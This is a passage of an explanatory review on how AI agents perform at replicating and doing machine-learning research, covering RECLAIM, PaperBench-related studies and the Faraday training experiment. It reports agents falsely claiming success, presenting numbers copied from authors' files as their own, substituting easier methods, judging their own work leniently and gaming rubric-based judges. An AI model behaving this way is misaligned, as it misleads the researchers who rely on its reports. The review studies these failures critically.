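*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) supports the idea that the quality of the extra information matters. It describes a knowledge graph that links papers to the techniques they use, and each technique to working code. The researchers built the graph from 42 related papers, leaving out every repository that PaperBench forbids. They tested it on five PaperBench papers, using code-only scoring and the best of three runs. Scores rose by an average of about 7 to 11 points, depending on the model and harness. With o3-mini and the PaperCoder harness, the score rose from 42.3% to 53.2%.

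The gains varied widely between papers. With o3-mini in a simple harness, the graph added 24 points for a paper on how a training method makes language models less toxic, but nothing for one on reinforcement learning. In tests with PaperCoder, removing the code from the graph lowered the score by 4.6 points, while removing the written descriptions of techniques lowered it by only 1.1. Raw code snippets helped, but unchecked versions that a language model had tidied up could mislead the agent because they looked relevant but were not.

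### Information or extra computation?

An agent given more information often makes more model calls, runs more tests and writes more code. Any of these could raise its score, so a gain after adding information does not prove that the information caused it.

This problem is most serious for Hu and colleagues' ReproAgent, which keeps a permanent list of requirements taken from the paper and attaches evidence from related code repositories to them. On PaperBench's code-only variant with Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 39.7%. The score fell to 21.6% without the evidence from other repositories and to 25.6% without the list of requirements. At first sight, information from outside the paper added about 18 points.

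But the full system used about 17.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per paper, compared with 4.0 million without the outside evidence and 4.4 million without the requirements. It also ran for about four times as long. The median number of related repositories it had prepared per paper was zero, so it had no outside code to use for at least 11 of the 20 papers. Yet the full version beat the reduced one on all 20. On the papers without outside code, the advantage must have come from something else, such as extra planning and computation, or from chance, since each paper was run only once in each condition.

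The list of requirements contained only information already in the paper, but removing it still lowered the score by 14 points. For one paper, about adapting image classifiers with masks, the score fell from 53.8% to 21.3% because the agent left out baselines and variants that the paper names. The agent could read these requirements but did not carry them through to the finished code. A more complete paper would not fix this, because the failure was in organisation and checking.

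The knowledge graph results are better evidence that information affects scores. Two of the three harnesses had the same one-hour limit with and without the graph, and scores still rose by about 7 or 8 points on average. Building the graph also took computation, but this was done before the run began.

AutoExperiment gives a rough measure of how much extra computation helps without new information. Letting agents take more actions raised the pass rate to about 39%, where it levelled off. Making five attempts and using the correct answers to pick the best added 10 to 13 points, but a real agent doesn't have those answers. When the models had to choose among their own attempts, they achieved only part of that gain. Extra computation therefore helps most when the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and a paper with missing details gives it less to check against.

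### What remains when the information is there

Missing information causes a substantial part of the difficulty, but the models of 2024 and 2025 still failed often when they were given it. They still had to turn a description into working code, find their own bugs and keep track of every requirement until the end. These are engineering problems, though replication seems to make them worse because the agent must build more on its own code and has fewer ways to check it.

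The effects of information and skill multiply, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of an agent's failures. Suppose an agent has all the information it needs for half of its tasks, and can carry out 40% of those. It succeeds on 20% of all its tasks, and filling every gap would raise this to 40%. An agent that can carry out 90% would go from 45% to 90%. The same omissions lower the weaker agent's success rate by 20 percentage points and the stronger agent's by 45. On this reasoning, incomplete papers should hold agents back more as their engineering improves.

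However, better agents may need to be told less. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 only a summary, it compensated for some of the missing detail by exploring the codebase and trying several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder filled some gaps from memory, in one case recalling the internet standards for writing dates. An agent replicating a paper could likewise fill gaps by following common conventions and running small experiments, though less reliably where the authors made an unusual choice.

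## Records of agents' runs: where attempts fail

An agent's log contains its commands, their output and often its reasoning, so a reader can look for where an attempt went wrong. In September 2026 Salunkhe and colleagues published logs from almost 400 attempts along with their benchmark, RECLAIM. It uses papers as their authors left them, some with code and some without, whereas the controlled experiments removed code or detail on purpose.

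### How RECLAIM sets its tasks

All 100 papers come from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference. Before any agent started, the researchers fixed one result from each paper to reproduce. For SharpZO, the prompt-tuning method, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, reported for one particular model tuned on 16 labelled satellite images per class. The agent gets the target, the paper's source text and links to whatever the authors released. The experiment is small, and the SharpZO paper reports that it took 12.7 minutes on one GPU. Where a paper states no tolerance, a result may differ from the reported value by up to 5% of that value, which for SharpZO would allow anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%.

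Sixty-two of the targets are single values like this one. Most of the others require the method to beat a stated baseline (21 papers) or clear a threshold (14).

The authors' releases determine a paper's tier:

- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns), so the agent only has to run or evaluate them.
- **Retrain** (33 papers): the authors released code but no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
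- **Reimplement** (33 papers): the authors released no code, so the agent has to replicate the result from scratch, using public data.

Each run gets 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 GPU, depending on how much the experiment is expected to need. The agent can take up to 300 turns. Afterwards a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces the reported number back to the command that produced it and scores the run from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and 6 or 7 as a partial result. A run gets zero if the agent presents a number copied from the paper as its own result.

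Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models from 2026 once on each paper, all in the same simple harness. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents available in late 2026 might do considerably better than this:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
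| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

Even the best agent failed on most of the Run papers, whose authors had released everything. On the Reimplement papers, which came without code, Muse Spark had the highest success rate, at 15%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced more Run papers than Reimplement papers, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time (z = 2.7). It also did worse on Retrain papers, which required training a model, than on Run papers, but that gap could easily be chance (z = 1.2), and the other three agents did no worse on Retrain papers. Having to train a model therefore seems to have mattered much less than having to write the code.

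The agents differed more in how often they got at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. On Retrain papers, Muse Spark got at least a partial result 23 times out of 33, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so only nine times. The gap in full reproductions was smaller, with nine for Muse Spark and five for MiniMax-M2.7.

### Were the papers without code harder anyway?

Each paper's tier depended on what its authors chose to release, not on random assignment, so papers without code may differ in other ways. They did have bigger experiments. The researchers estimated that the average target needed 4.2 H100-hours in the Run tier, 11.5 in Retrain and 19.1 in Reimplement. Of the 12 papers with 96-hour grants, eight were in Reimplement and none in Run. The agents' 48 attempts at those 12 papers produced only one reproduction.

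Dropping the 12 largest papers roughly corrects for this, since the remaining Retrain and Reimplement papers have a similar mix of 8-hour and 32-hour grants. Of these, the agents reproduced 24% or 25% of the Retrain papers but only 12% or 13% of the Reimplement papers, depending on which tier the one large success came from. So the size of the experiments probably explains little of the gap between these two tiers.

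Authors who release no code might also write less complete papers, although Raff's replication record showed no clear sign of that. Contamination could widen the gap too, because all four models came out after the papers and may have trained on the released code, while the Reimplement papers had no public code.

### What went wrong

A language model read each log, together with the judge's verdict, and chose one label for the main thing that happened:

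| Label | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran, outside tolerance | The agent ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Reproduced | The agent ran the right experiment and hit the target | 72 |
| Reimplemented but did not check the result | The agent wrote its own version of the method, or part of it, and never checked it against a number in the paper | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | The agent ran a different experiment from the one behind the target | 46 |
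| Wrong artifact measured | The agent tested a different model file, dataset or data split | 38 |
| Failed before any number was produced | The software worked, but the run ended without a result | 31 |
| Build and dependency failures | The agent spent most of the run trying to install or repair software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | The agent read, downloaded and planned, then stopped | 13 |
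| Echoed a shipped number | The agent's own result missed, so it reported a better one from a file in the authors' repository | 9 |

Another 28 attempts have no label. The judge counted 73 reproductions rather than 72, because one successful run has the "wrong artifact" label.

Unchecked reimplementation was the most common mistake. It accounted for 38 attempts at Reimplement papers and 25 in the other two tiers, where agents sometimes rewrote code they could have run. In one case, MiniMax-M2.7 was aiming for 65.9% accuracy. Its reimplementation of the paper's baseline reached 54.21%, compared with the 61.4% the paper reported. The agent printed the two baseline figures one above the other but kept building on its own copy, and its version of the full method never got past 40.82%. A baseline that far off usually means there is a problem with the data, the training or the test, which adding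 the new method won't fix.

The two stronger agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark, made this mistake 20 times between them, while the other two made it 43 times. But the stronger agents tested the wrong artifact slightly more often, 21 times against 17. The authors are partly to blame for those errors, because for seven papers the released configuration or model description gave a different setting from the paper.

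Installing software was seldom the main obstacle, and the few cases were partly due to the researchers' use of machines with ARM processors, which some packages did not support. It was the main obstacle in only one of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's runs. The rarity of installation problems fits the results from CORE-Bench, where recent agents could nearly always get existing code to work.

The 76 runs whose results fell outside the tolerance are the hardest to interpret. They make up almost a quarter of the unsuccessful runs, and only 15 of them were attempts at Reimplement papers. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' errors from random variation or mistakes in the papers, and some of the agents may have done everything right.

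A few of the labels are also debatable. One target was an average precision of 46.3% for CQ-DINO, a system that detects objects in images. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model and got exactly 46.3%. It had to rewrite a scoring step that ran out of memory, and it confirmed that its version gave the same output as the original on 3,000 images. The judge gave the run 4 out of 10 and the log reader labelled it "wrong experiment", because the benchmark's entry described training the model rather than evaluating it. But the agent arguably did what the task asked, since its instructions were to score a released model, not retrain it, when that evaluation was the paper's main result. The benchmark's estimate of 0.64 GPU-hours for the target also looks much more like the time needed for an evaluation than for training.

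### What successful runs did

When agents had the authors' main script, running it was almost necessary for success but far from sufficient. Agents ran it in 58 of the 73 successful runs and 160 of the 299 labelled failures, but those totals include Reimplement papers, for which agents had no such script. Excluding those papers, agents ran it in nearly all the successes and in between 77% and 89% of the failures.

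Successful agents also disclosed their changes to released code and showed that these did not alter the calculation behind the result. When they had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a figure in the paper before using much GPU time on it. Small trial runs were a weaker sign of success, appearing in 62% of the successes and 49% of the failures.

In one success, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to train a language model with a technique called LayerNorm Scaling and reach a perplexity of 25.76 (lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better). The first test of the released code crashed, so the agent compared that code with an older copy that the authors had attached to their conference submission. It found that the authors had renamed the option for their method "LNS". The program converted the user's input to lower case but then looked for the name in capitals, so the method never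 switched on. The agent corrected the comparison and confirmed that the option now changed the model's output before it started training. It reached a perplexity of 24.93, which the judge accepted.

This was careful work, but the accepted number is weak evidence that the method helps. The agent also trained an ordinary model without LayerNorm Scaling and got a perplexity of 25.07, where the paper had reported 26.73. The method improved perplexity by 0.97 points in the paper but by only 0.14 in the agent's single pair of runs. The ordinary model's perplexity is also within 5% of the target, so an agent could have hit the target without using the method.

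Qwen3.6-27B came across a similar bug and handled it badly. It was trying to reproduce a result from a paper on TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of points. The paper reported that TTPL's routes were 3.25% longer than the best ones when an optional feature called MVDF was off. But the paper's script treated the text "False" as true, so MVDF stayed on whatever the user entered. The agent got 2.86% with both settings and correctly identified the bug, but in its next turn it wrote that it was running with MVDF off. It then reported a successful reproduction, even though the paper's table listed 2.86% for the version with MVDF on.

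Qwen3.6-27B had the code, the data, the trained model and the correct diagnosis, and it had used only 0.4 of its 8 GPU-hours, so more detail in the paper would not have helped.

### Unspent compute and false reports of success

The agents used just 18.5% of the GPU time available to them. This doesn't necessarily mean they gave up early, because they were instructed to use only what the experiment needed and not to pad their runs. The researchers also estimated that an agent running all 100 experiments once would use only about 45% of its total GPU time.

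It is fairer to compare the compute the agents used with what the experiments should have needed. They used only about 41% of that, and about 11% on the 12 largest papers. These percentages are rough, since only 20 of the 100 estimates came directly from the papers. Still, the agents can rarely have run the largest papers' experiments in full. Their grants would have covered full runs, so something else must have stopped them.

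One MiniMax-M2.7 run stopped early. Its target was an accuracy of about 46% on a set of arithmetic word problems, and its first complete attempt got 39%. The agent had noticed that the authors' file contained 200 test problems, while the paper described 300. It estimated that a rerun on the full set would take about 2.1 GPU-hours, and it had 31 left. Instead, it reported the 39% and finished after 17 of its 300 turns. The instructions had told agents to try any distinct fix they had already named if they still had budget. The agent acknowledged that it had missed the target, and the judge scored the run as a partial result. Most agents in PaperBench's launch experiments also often stopped with time left.

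Agents were often wrong about whether they had succeeded. They reported a reproduction in 128 runs, and at least 55 of those reports were false by the judge's standard. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the judge confirmed only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 successes, but the judge confirmed 27, so it failed to recognise at least eight. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success will stop too soon, and one that does not recognise a success may waste effort or spoil the result by continuing.

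### When the agent has to design the research

In an August 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in longer projects. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

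This was a test of original research, not replication. The agents had no published method to follow, so they could fail for lack of a good idea, which a replicating agent can take from the paper.

The agents were Claude Opus 4.8 running in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPU time based on the original authors' estimates of what the question required. Those authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

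Engineering wasn't the problem, although nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did the technical work alone, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the harness. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

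Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor papers to five weaknesses:

- **Judgement about evidence.** The detector agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".
- **Creative problem-solving.** AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments.
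- **Backtracking.** The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

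The researchers then repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. They saw many of the same weaknesses, including experiments too small to be conclusive. But this agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and began a larger test only when little was left. So agents do not always underspend, but the agents in these runs all planned the timing of their spending poorly.

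The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. Agents had no way to report that they had failed to find an answer, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and that this could have influenced how they read the logs.

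Weaknesses in judging evidence and in backtracking matter most for replication. An agent that tries one small version of an experiment, sees no effect and blames the paper makes the same mistake as the detector agent. Creativity matters less, although diagnosing an unexplained gap still takes some.

### Failing with the code, the data and the requirements

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents more to start from. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or recent papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. The agents got the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions in advance. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if they stopped before judging their work complete. This is also original research, but a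 human had chosen the direction and described what success would look like.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Missing a single condition was enough to fail a paper, so this result makes the work look worse than it was. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 83.6% of the conditions for carrying out the studies. The most common fault, in 128 papers, was missing files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so it may have favoured its own.

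Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agent's logs and found that it had judged its own work too leniently in 58. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall without trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the same faulty script, it could not detect the four missing experiments and reported 41 out of 41 complete. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

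Different definitions can explain much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing, and found no significant cheating. Lee and colleagues report that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, but that check also covered carelessness. Its most common violation was a mismatch between a paper and its code (90 papers), and only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as computed results. But 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed, which is a serious fault even if the agent had lost track. The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the check on all 15 of its papers. Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

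Lee and colleagues compared each agent's runs and found no sign that the longer ones produced papers that met more conditions. This doesn't prove that extra time is useless, because agents may have spent longer on harder problems. But it suggests that making an agent continue will achieve little if the agent can't see what is wrong with its work.

### Missing information or missing checks?

Agents often failed even with complete materials, as we would expect if poor checking and persistence cause most failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 20 of the 34 papers whose authors had released everything, and the researchers had verified that the files were available. The TTPL run is a clear example. Agents showed the same habits in the two studies of original research, where they didn't have to decipher an incomplete description of someone else's method.

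In RECLAIM, agents' success rate fell by more than half when they didn't have the paper's code. This is consistent with missing information being the main cause of failure, but released code also reduces the amount of work agents have to do, in addition to supplying missing details. The earlier agents in AutoExperiment often failed even when they had only one missing function to write. Some of RECLAIM's drop would therefore probably remain even if every paper were complete.

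The failure labels can't settle the question, because a single run may have both problems. An agent gets the label for unchecked reimplementation if it ignored a number in the paper that could have exposed an error. The error may still have come from a detail the paper left out, and checking would have revealed the error but not necessarily its cause.

Muse Spark attempted a Reimplement paper on compressing neural networks. The target was 79.01% accuracy at sorting images into ten classes, with the network compressed by 94.35%. The agent coded the paper's training rule as written, but in a brief test it reached only 11.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A standard training rule reached 83.26%, so the agent switched to it, got 89.26% at the required compression and reported success because it had beaten the target. The judge gave it zero because it had effectively run the kind of method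 the paper argues against.

The 11.8% may come from the agent's code, which multiplies each gradient (the signal used to adjust the network) by the learning rate twice. With a learning rate that suits a standard rule, the updates would then be tiny and the network would stay almost untrained. If that was the problem, the agent might have found a suitable learning rate for this rule by running a few short trials at higher rates. It had used only 1.3 of its 8 GPU-hours.

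## A training experiment: teaching a model to replicate

If agents replicate papers badly because their developers trained them on closed-ended tasks, training them on replication should help, even with papers from other fields, and should help more than rewriting their instructions. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues at the company Inherent published a test of this idea. They built a collection of replication tasks called Replica and trained an agent called Faraday on most of them. By their judge's scores, Faraday replicated figures better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

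### The Replica tasks

Replica contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each has the same form as the dropout task: the agent gets an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to redraw a missing figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the figures and blanked them out, and the researchers checked every task by hand. The training set has 242 tasks from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The other 68 tasks, which Faraday never trained on, come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Because a model does most of the work of making each task, Falck and colleagues estimate that three large conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year.

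Experiments that don't fit into the hour have to be scaled down, which makes the task more underspecified, because a paper describes the full experiment and seldom explains which parts can safely shrink. One task comes from a paper on how language models learn facts, which trains a model on biographies of invented people, trains it further on new people, and measures how much it forgets about the old ones. An agent can use a smaller model and fewer people and still measure forgetting. But if it combines the errors on old and new people into one number, the experiment can no longer show forgetting, and the rubric suggests half marks for implementation.

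Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric like this for each task. It did not have access to the missing figure, so the rubric focuses on the paper's claim rather than exact values. GPT-5.5 judges each run. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, log and plot alongside the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores five qualities from 0 to 1: visual similarity to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, good use of the available compute, and scientific integrity. The run's score is the average of the five. Faraday has no access to the rubric and receives no score during the run.

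### A small model directing a large one

Faraday is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next, but it is instructed not to write code. It gives each programming job to OpenAI's Codex, which runs GPT-5.5. By one outside estimate, GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Faraday.

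The coding agent sees neither the task nor Faraday's conversation, so Faraday has to tell it what to do and give details such as which GPU is available and how much time is left. Faraday's instructions recommend making many small requests instead of one big one, so that it can correct mistakes early. Later in training, runs averaged about 50 turns.

### How each training step worked

At each step, Faraday attempted ten tasks eight times each. The training method was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. Comparing attempts within a task helps because tasks differ in difficulty. A score of 0.5 may be excellent for a recent paper on language models but poor for an old one on decision trees.

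The comparison gives each run an advantage, which is positive if the run did better than the others and negative if it did worse. Ordinary GRPO normalises the rewards across all the runs of a task, as *Dr.Credit* (2026) explains. Falck and colleagues used a leave-one-out version, which normally subtracts the average reward of the other seven runs:

advantage of run i = reward of run i − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7

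Suppose the eight runs of one task score 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30. Each run's advantage is its score minus the average of the other seven. The best run has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.457 = 0.343, the worst has 0.30 − 0.529 = −0.229, and the three runs that scored 0.50 have zero. Training makes the choices in the best run more likely and those in the worst run less likely. It also limits the size of each update and applies a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

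The judge is a language model, so it may give the same run a different score each time. If eight runs are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores may be noise, and the model would learn from that noise. Later in training, the researchers therefore had the judge score each run three times and averaged the scores. The best run's 0.80 might be the average of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.85. If the errors are independent, averaging three scores cuts the typical error by about 42%.

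A single score for an hour's work also doesn't show which decisions were good. The judge therefore gave each turn a weight, and the researchers rescaled the weights to average 1 over all the tokens in the run. For example, a run might have three turns: a 200-token plan, a 600-token request to the coding agent and a 200-token check of the results. If the rescaled weights are 2, 0.5 and 1.5, the advantage of 0.343 becomes 0.686 per token in the plan, 0.172 in the request and 0.515 in the check. The total over the 1,000 tokens stays the same, but the plan has more influence on what the model learns. The judge tended to give more weight to the early and middle parts of a run, and to turns in which Faraday delegated work.

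Falck and colleagues added these techniques during training:

| Steps | Coding agent | Time per run | Scores per run | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Equal for all turns |
| 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 1 | Equal for all turns |
| 491–659 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | Weighted by turn |

For the last 24 steps, they also corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks. At ten tasks a step, the whole process covered the training set about 27 times, with more than 200 attempts at each task.

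### Removing parts of the method

To test the turn weights, Falck and colleagues went back to a late version of Faraday and continued training with equal credit for all turns. The average reward collapsed after about 50 steps, but kept rising when training used the weights. However, Faraday had already trained for almost 490 steps with equal credit, so the weights may matter mainly late in training.

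In another test, the researchers trained the same Qwen model to do its own programming. It scored lower than Faraday had after the same number of steps, although it had an hour per run and Faraday had only half an hour at that stage. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. This version used the turn weights and other settings from the final stage of Faraday's training, so turn weights apparently don't guarantee stability.

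Faraday's skills did not depend on one particular coding agent. A version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini scored higher on the held-out tasks when the researchers replaced that agent with GPT-5.5, without further training.

### Faraday against Claude and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Both ran at extra-high reasoning effort, with the same materials, time and GPU as Faraday, and each agent attempted every task eight times. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would score highest on about a third. On the held-out tasks, Faraday's average score was a modest 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

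The 60% on the held-out tasks is more informative than the 73% on the training tasks, which partly reflects familiarity, since Faraday had practised each training task more than 200 times by the time of the comparison. The held-out tasks came from different sciences, but they had the same format, and most of the papers still involved training a machine-learning model. The result therefore shows that Faraday's skills carry over to new subjects, but not to a different kind of replication, such as PaperBench.

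The untrained Qwen model scored lowest of all the agents tested, even though it ran in the same harness as Faraday and had the same access to GPT-5.5. Using a coding agent was therefore not enough to produce Faraday's high score. GPT-5.5 did better alone than when the untrained model directed it, but worse than when the trained model did.

### Could a better prompt do the same?

Falck and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 already had the necessary skills and only needed better instructions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.5 attempted ten training tasks eight times each, and Claude revised the prompt after studying all the runs so far and the judge's comments on them.

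The final prompt is detailed and mostly sensible. Its instructions include listing every condition in the figure before coding, training the real method rather than imitating its output, and repeating experiments with at least three seeds. Another instruction, labelled "the most-ignored rule", is to use the full hour, with a warning that agents often submit with more than 40 minutes left. But GPT-5.5 scored hardly any better with this prompt than with the original one, and Faraday kept nearly all of its lead.

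This is good evidence that telling an agent about its bad habits does not correct them, but weaker evidence that no prompt could match training. The prompt optimisation used 1,920 runs, whereas Faraday's training used more than 50,000. The final prompt also begins by telling the agent to open the reference figure, which the agent doesn't have. Falck and colleagues optimised the prompt only for GPT-5.5, although Claude was the stronger rival.

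### What Faraday did differently

The researchers read the runs in which Faraday had its largest leads. One task came from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, which are neural networks with memory cells. The missing figure showed trained networks producing a regular rectangular wave, which requires precise timing. At first, the networks failed to learn this in both Faraday's run and GPT-5.5's. Faraday's coding agent tried to construct a working network by hand instead of training one, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting weights and added training objectives that pushed its network towards the right behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed the desired result. Its plot might look right, but the experiment would no longer test whether such a network can learn the timing by itself.

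Another held-out task concerned a 2018 paper on designing molecules. The paper's method trains a network to represent molecules as points in a continuous space, then searches that space for promising points and turns them back into molecules. Faraday built a model that could do this, and fell back on a known molecule only when the model's output was invalid. GPT-5.5 simplified the method so much that its version could not turn points back into molecules, so every molecule in its figure came from the original dataset.

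Falck and colleagues conclude from examples like these that Faraday is the more rigorous scientist, but they chose the examples for their large score gaps. On average across the training tasks, Faraday and Claude scored about the same for faithful implementation and scientific integrity. Faraday's lead came from experimental depth, support for the paper's claim and visual similarity. Much of its advantage may therefore come from running more thorough experiments, which fits the explanation that agents usually lack persistence.

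Falck and colleagues also argue that Faraday has learned to value new insights for their own sake. Their evidence is that its plots improved during nine held-out tasks, although it received no score. But they used the strongest of eight runs for each task and tracked the best score so far, which cannot fall, so some apparent progress was almost inevitable.

The original authors reviewed four of Faraday's replications, each of a different paper, and their verdicts were mixed. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", but another comment was that "the problem selected is probably too easy". They also criticised parts of the write-ups and some needlessly convoluted code.

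### Blind rankings by human experts

In a separate study, 11 PhD students and graduates ranked runs by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which agent had produced each run. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), above Claude in 80% and above GPT-5.5 in 88%.

However, the researchers included only sets of runs in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The study therefore shows that people usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday much higher, but not that Faraday is better on average. Even if the three agents were equally good on average, Faraday would sometimes produce a much better run than the others, and people would probably notice. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a larger study with randomly selected tasks.

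### Altered papers and larger experiments

Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 variants of figures from ten papers, changing either the dataset or the claim. Claude rewrote the paper, caption and figure to match, so remembering the published result was of little use. Faraday had a higher average score than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants.

This makes it less likely that Faraday was relying on memory, but the variants with a changed claim are an odd test. For example, Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, includes a correction step, and the original paper found that training could become unstable without it. The variant's claim is that the step is unnecessary. If the original paper was right, an honest experiment may contradict the new claim, and it's unclear how the judge should score that. Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge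 on imagined papers.

The researchers also had Faraday and Claude replicate eight figures at full scale, using up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs. Each agent made one attempt per figure. Faraday scored higher on average and won five of the eight comparisons. If the agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five 36% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that its advantage extends to larger experiments. They also hadn't validated the judge at this scale.

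### Did the judge's preferences inflate the gain?

GPT-5.5 judged Faraday throughout its training and then judged the final comparison. Faraday may therefore have learned to produce work that this particular judge scores highly, in addition to learning how to replicate papers. GPT-5.5 was also Faraday's coding agent and one of the models Faraday was compared with. If it scored its own code too highly, the comparison with Claude would be unfair, though the comparison with GPT-5.5 would be less affected.

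Training on rubrics has gone wrong in this way elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The judges had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out important aspects of a good answer.

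Falck and colleagues argue that their approach may make such gaming less likely. A test written in advance gives an agent a fixed target to exploit, whereas their judge examines the whole run afterwards. The judge can also rerun the code, which gives it much more evidence than the text of a medical answer would. But the five qualities it scores stayed the same, and over thousands of runs a model could learn to satisfy them without seeing the rubric. Each held-out task had its own new rubric, so only general preferences could have carried over, perhaps for extra experiments or a certain style of write-up.

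*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a check that would help here. During training, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family both regularly score the model on unseen tasks. If the first judge's scores rise faster than the second's, the model is probably learning to score well with the first judge in particular. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would not create this pattern. Falck and colleagues had some suitable data from an earlier study in which people ranked runs from four periods of Faraday's training. They used those rankings to compare judges and did not report whether people thought the later runs were better.

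### Was closed-ended training the cause?

If an unbiased judge confirmed the whole gain, omissions from the papers couldn't explain why Faraday did better on the held-out tasks, because the other agents read the same incomplete papers. Some of the information needed for a better replication must then have been available to those agents too, either in the papers or through experiments.

But this doesn't show that closed-ended training caused their difficulties. Practice usually improves performance, whatever made it poor. Faraday also learned to direct a coding agent, plan an hour's work and write a report that the judge would credit, and other kinds of training might teach these skills equally well. The experiment also doesn't separate a lack of training from a lack of persistence, because training may make an agent more persistent.

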